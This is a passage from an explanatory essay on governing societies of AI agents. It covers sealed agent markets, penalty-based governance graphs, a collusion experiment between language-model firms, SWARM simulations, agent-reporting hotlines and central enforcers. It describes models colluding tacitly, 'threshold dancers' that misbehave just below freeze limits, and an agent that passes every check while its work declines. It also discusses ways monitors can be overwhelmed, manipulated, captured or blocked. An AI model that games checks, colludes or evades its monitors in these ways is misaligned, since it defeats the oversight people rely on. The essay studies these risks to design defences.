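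AIs could also change the law in a way that hurts humans, even if it applies equally to both. Suppose a plot of land earns 8 a year for an AI and 3 for a human owner, and a new law taxes every such plot 5 a year. The AI keeps 3 a year, while the human loses 2 and eventually has to sell. Both live under the same law, as Hanson wanted. Agents that cared only about upholding that law would collect the tax and evict an owner who couldn't pay, while agents that cared about people would have a reason to change it.

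## Institutions designed for societies of agents

The whistleblowers in DeepMind's swarm could protest but not punish, because nobody had given them that power before they started work. The idea of building such powers into a system in advance is older than language models. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) traces it to tools from the early 2000s such as ISLANDER, which let designers specify the rules and roles of a society of agents, and AMELI, which applied those rules while the agents ran and penalised violations. Recent proposals do the same for agents built on language models. Their designers write the rules, keep the records and set the penalties themselves, instead of waiting for order to emerge from trade and gossip.

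### A market with walls

The broadest design comes from *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), by five researchers at Google DeepMind. They start from the possibility that AGI will first appear in a group of agents, none of which has general intelligence alone. They call this the *patchwork AGI hypothesis*. In their example, one agent splits up the job of writing a financial report. A second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the revenue figures, and a fourth writes code to find trends. The first then assembles a report that none of them could have produced alone.

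The argument for the hypothesis is mostly economic. Companies rarely pay for the most capable model when a cheap specialist will do, so Tomašev and colleagues expect many specialised agents, plus software that sends each task to the right one. They also noted that most models failed at software tasks that take a person more than about three hours. That limit has risen quickly, and METR's May 2026 figures put one model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. A single agent may therefore become general before any patchwork does. Market rules would still be useful if several such agents had to deal with one another.

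A patchwork could form without anyone noticing, because there would be no single system to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can solve but no member can solve alone, and watching for clusters of agents that keep working together.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a market inside a sandbox, a controlled environment cut off from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Sealing it completely would be safest, but agents that can't affect the outside world are of little use. They prefer a partly sealed market, in which information and results pass only through monitored gates and a person approves any output with real consequences. This could take as many checkers as agents, if every agent produced one such output a minute and each output took a person a minute to check. They recognise that a capable system might also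 overwhelm or manipulate its checkers.

Each agent in the market, including any created by another agent, has a cryptographic identity tied to a legal owner. A tamper-proof ledger records decisions so that investigators can trace a harm back through a chain of agents. Access depends on reputation, and an agent that breaches trust can lose its credentials and its deposit. Automatic "circuit breakers" slow or halt trading when, for example, one group suddenly takes over most of the computing power. Agents also pay fees for harm they cause to others. An agent that fills a shared database with text that is 95 per cent duplicate would pay a high fee, because it makes every other agent's searches slower and less accurate.

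Several independent bodies of trained people would oversee all this, with the authority to investigate and intervene. Software would have to do much of the monitoring, since agents deal with one another far faster than people can follow.

The design has 27 measures in four layers, covering the market, the individual agents, monitoring and law. Each layer is meant to catch what the others miss, but this would work badly if they all relied on AI judges running on the same model.

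Tomašev and colleagues report no experiments and say that many of the measures still need development. Other researchers have tested a few parts, such as fines, audits and automatic freezes, in small markets and simulations. The sealed market as a whole, with its overseers, legal identities and insurance, remains a proposal. It isn't meant to replace safe design, because every agent would have to be aligned, meaning that it does what people intend, before it could enter.

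### Making cheating unprofitable

Pierucci and colleagues rely less on what agents are like inside. They think capable agents may form goals of their own, ignore instructions that get in the way, and drift into collusion even if each one seemed harmless in tests. They therefore want rules that make it in an agent's interest to obey, whatever its goals.

Pierucci and colleagues borrow a distinction between norms and rules from the political scientists Crawford and Ostrom. "Firms must set their output independently" is a norm, which works only on those who care about it. Adding "or else they pay a fine" turns it into a rule. They write such rules into a *governance graph*, a public chart of the standings an agent can have and the events that change its standing. A detector called the Oracle looks for violations. A Controller then imposes the penalty, and it can do only what the chart allows.

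The simplest chart has two standings, active and suspended. It's easy to understand, but a small pricing error brings the same penalty as forming a cartel, and a bold agent may decide that breaking the rules is worth an occasional suspension. A longer chart uses graduated sanctions, from a warning to a fine to a suspension, with routes back to good standing.

A companion paper with the same main title says how large the penalties must be. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, give the condition

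pS ≥ Δπ,

where Δπ is the gain from cheating, S is what the cheat loses if the institution punishes it, and p is the probability that this happens.

Suppose an agent gains 100 by cheating and the institution catches one cheat in five. To deter cheating, the sanction must exceed 500, because a cheat loses only a fifth of it on average. But an agent whose property and future trade are worth only 150 can't lose more than that, however harsh the rules are, so the institution would have to catch more than two in three cheats to deter it. If the agent's owner puts up a deposit of 350, the agent and its owner together have 500 to lose, and catching just over one in five is enough, provided the agent cares about its owner's money.

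The condition works only if the gain and the chance of punishment cover the same period. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measure the gain per round but the chance of punishment over a whole monitoring period. If that period lasts ten rounds, an agent that gains 100 a round could collect up to 1,000 while facing a 20 per cent chance of punishment in total, and a sanction of 500 would no longer deter it.

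Pierucci and colleagues' own version leaves out the chance of detection and requires only that the sanction exceed the largest gain from cheating. That is enough if the Oracle catches every cheat. But if it catches only one in five, a sanction of 101 for stealing 100 amounts to an average penalty of about 20.

They also claim that designers need to check the rules only once, however many agents join. Checking the agents themselves would mean looking for bad combinations, and 1,000 agents form 499,500 pairs. The advantage is real but smaller than they suggest, because the largest gain from cheating depends on who is in the market. Ten newcomers who pool their money and skills may be able to steal more than the designers allowed for, which would make the old sanction too small.

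### A trial with two firms

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested the graph on collusion between two firms, each run by a language model. In each round, the firms chose how much to make of the same two products, and each product's price fell as its total output rose. The firms can raise their profits by dividing the market so that each concentrates on one product. Earlier research had found that language models learn to do this without being told to collude and without talking to each other.

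The researchers compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. In the first, the firms had no rules. In the second, their instructions banned collusion. In the third, they faced the governance graph, which could fine them 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit and suspend them as a last resort. The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in same-model and mixed pairs. The collusion score ranges from 0 to 4 and reflects how far the firms specialised and dominated their products, compared with firms that compete independently.

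| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The written ban made little difference overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. Penalties reduced collusion in all six pairings, but the Controller had to use them often. It acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. Many firms seem to have changed course only after paying fines.

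Pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model, presumably because each firm could discover for itself that dividing the market was profitable. Using different models is still a good defence against shared blind spots.

The result probably overstates the institution's effect somewhat. The Oracle monitored concentration and specialisation, which the score also measured, so a firm could improve its score by making a little more of its rival's product while still keeping total output low and prices high. Total profits fell by 16 per cent, which suggests that competition increased, but fines account for part of the fall. Firms under the graph also received a notice each round about their standing and how to improve it, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices.

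Enforcement was also easy in this experiment. The enforcer was a simple program that saw every sale and could deduct any fine, and the firms couldn't bribe it, attack it or take their business elsewhere. The experiment is good evidence that enforced rules work better on these models than rules that are only written down, but it doesn't test whether a society of agents could build such an enforcer or keep it honest.

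### What strict rules cost

Rules can also harm honest agents. Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied this with SWARM, a program that simulates markets of five to ten agents. Most agents follow fixed scripts that make them honest, opportunistic, deceptive or openly hostile. Each simulation lasts 20 periods of 15 steps, and the researchers ran each one five times.

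SWARM estimates the probability that a deal was beneficial, rather than simply labelling it good or bad, from signs such as progress on the task and how much work somebody had to redo. Suppose the parties gain 2 from a good deal and lose 1 from a bad one, and a bad deal also does 2 units of harm to others. A deal with a 60 per cent chance of being good then has an expected gain of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 for the parties and an expected harm of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 to everyone else.

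The headline result is that welfare, the total gain to the agents, was 40 per cent lower with strict rules than without rules (109 against 181), while accepted deals were just as likely to be harmful. This comparison isn't fair, because the strict market had seven agents, one of them hostile, while the market without rules had five, none of them hostile, and the payoffs also differed. Simulations that changed one rule at a time are better evidence.

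| Rule | Setting | Chance that an accepted deal was harmful | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on deals | none | 29.4% | 136 |
| | 30% | 31.3% | 72 |
| Random audits | none | 29.9% | 112 |
| | half of all deals | 30.0% | 107 |
| Freeze an agent when its harm score passes | 0.20 | 33.5% | 38 |
| | 0.35 | 30.0% | 109 |
| | 0.80 | 32.7% | 147 |
| Reputation carried into the next period | 70% | 30.3% | 108 |
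| | all of it | 29.2% | 118 |
| Expected harm charged to the parties | none | 31.5% | 262 |
| | all of it | 31.5% | −68 |

None of these rules made the market much safer. The freeze worked best at a middle setting. A very strict freeze destroyed most of the market's value and made the remaining deals worse.

But an agent scripted to cheat can't be deterred. If the fine goes up, it keeps cheating and pays more, so these simulations measure the burden of rules but give little evidence of whether the rules work. Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge this limit. In a related simulation, agents could adjust which deals they accepted. When they also had to pay for all the harm they caused, harm was 34 per cent lower and welfare more than twice as high as with agents whose standards stayed fixed.

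SWARM also includes "threshold dancers", agents that misbehave as much as they can without triggering a freeze. In another test, an agent cut its costs by 98 per cent over 579 interactions by letting the quality of its work decline. It passed every pass-or-fail check, but the continuous scores showed the decline.

The two DeepMind-inspired designs respond to this problem in opposite ways. Tomašev and colleagues want the limits that trigger an intervention to change over time and stay hidden, as in a financial audit. Pierucci and colleagues want the whole chart to be public, so that agents know what they risk and outsiders can check the enforcer. A sensible compromise would be to publish the rules and penalties but keep secret which deals the monitor will inspect, much as tax authorities do.

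### A number for agents to call

Agents can also make detection more likely if somebody listens to them. In September 2026, Euronews (*Got a rogue AI?*) and other outlets reported on a new kind of hotline that encourages agents to inform on one another.

The Argentine broadcaster Cadena 3 describes two contact lines for AI agents in *Lanzan líneas de contacto para que agentes de IA informen*. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research and one of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack, created the AI Contact Hotline for agents that can fetch web pages but do nothing else online. Such an agent writes its message into the address of the page it requests. The page it gets back can contain a reply, so the two sides can converse. Agents had used a similar trick to post on the German developers' wiki.

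The second service, agenthotline.ai, is for agents with full internet access. They file a report with a one-line command, without a browser or email account, and can choose to make it public. Humans can file reports too.

The Contact Hotline gives agents an emergency link to human researchers, according to *Les agents d'IA disposent désormais de plateformes sur lesquelles faire des dénonciations*, an article on a French technology site. Before a report can stop anything, those researchers have to decide whether it is true and, if they don't run the accused agent, persuade whoever does to act. The Austrian newspaper Heute, in *KI-Agenten haben jetzt eine eigene Hotline*, counted three reports from agents, far too few to judge the idea by. Two of them were about an incident at Hugging Face.

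Some of OpenAI's attackers had seen no easy way to report, and the hotlines do provide one. For agents that don't regard reporting as their task, agenthotline.ai offers text that owners can add to their instructions. According to Heute, the text is an instruction to report at once any credible evidence they find of unauthorised access, a security breach or the misuse of login details.

False alarms could be a bigger problem than agents failing to report. Suppose a million agents are at work, 100 of them witness a real break-in, and half of those report it. If one in 1,000 of the remaining agents sends a mistaken report, 50 true reports arrive among about 1,000 false ones. According to the French article, a malicious agent could also flood the hotline on purpose, and rogue agents might learn to recognise and block calls to it. Owners may block calls too, because a company trying to stop agents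 from leaking its secrets in web addresses would also cut off the Contact Hotline.

### Who holds the force

Fines and reports do little against an agent that can resist, unless someone is strong enough to overpower it. Designers disagree most about who should have that power.

In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) described a community of AGIs that all police one another, and assumed that its members would have similar ethics. They thought the policing would work better if the AGIs could inspect one another's thoughts, and they had designed but not yet built a translation system to let them do this. They compared the community to Bitcoin, which depends on most of its network following the rules. They conceded that it couldn't stop a member that suddenly became far more powerful while its ethics changed, although that member might find it hard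 to seize what the others controlled.

The same paper describes an enforcer of the opposite kind, an "AGI Nanny" with the power to monitor and police all of humanity. It would have at least human-level intelligence but no inclination to improve or copy itself. It would forcibly prevent people from building more advanced AGI too early, and give up control once they knew how to build it safely. Goertzel and Pitt see no reason in principle why this couldn't succeed, but they ask how the Nanny could come to power ethically and what would happen if it behaved unpredictably.

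Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has proposed an AI "Leviathan". The name comes from Thomas Hobbes, who argued in 1651 that people can escape constant conflict only under a common power strong enough to keep them in order. In 2026 the research group Forethought proposed an unchallengeable "nightwatchman" for each star system.

A stronger enforcer deters more rogues but does more damage if it fails or somebody captures it. Suppose a rogue has 1 unit of strength, all the other agents together have 10, and some of those 10 belong to an official enforcer that fights the rogue alone. If the enforcer itself turns bad, the remaining agents have to defeat it. The contest function with m = 2 gives these chances of disaster:

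| Enforcer's strength | Rogue beats enforcer | Bad enforcer beats the rest | Total risk if 1% of enforcers turn bad | Total risk if 10% turn bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 6% | 19.9% | 18.6% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 50% | 4.3% | 8.5% |
| 9 | 1.2% | 99% | 2.2% | 11.0% |

The strongest enforcer is the best choice if it is very unlikely to turn bad. If the chance of that is above about 5 per cent, the enforcer with half the strength is safer. Goertzel and Pitt's network would do better than either if every member joined the fight, because the rogue would win only 1 per cent of the time and there would be no central enforcer to capture. If only a fifth of members joined, the rogue would win 20 per cent of the time.

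An enforcer that nobody can challenge can't be stopped if it turns bad, so it has to be built correctly the first time. This is the clearest case of the circularity objection. A separate enforcer for each star system might contain a failure. If 100 enforcers each had an independent 1 per cent chance of turning bad, people could expect to lose one system and keep 99, provided the bad one couldn't conquer its neighbours. If a shared design flaw meant that all 100 would turn bad together, there would be a 1 per cent chance of losing every system.

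Tomašev and colleagues face the same problem on a smaller scale. Their market needs a central system to issue identities, keep the ledger and halt trading. They warn that powerful people, or the patchwork AGI itself, could capture that system and switch off the safeguards or use them as weapons. They call for ways to keep the governors accountable but don't choose one.

Giving the work of detecting, judging and punishing to separate bodies can make capture harder. If each body had an independent 10 per cent chance of being captured, someone who needed to capture all three would succeed one time in 1,000. But dividing the work also lets more offenders escape. If each body succeeds in 90 per cent of genuine cases, only 73 per cent of offenders are punished, and the sanction needed to deter a theft of 100 rises from about 111 with a single body to 137.
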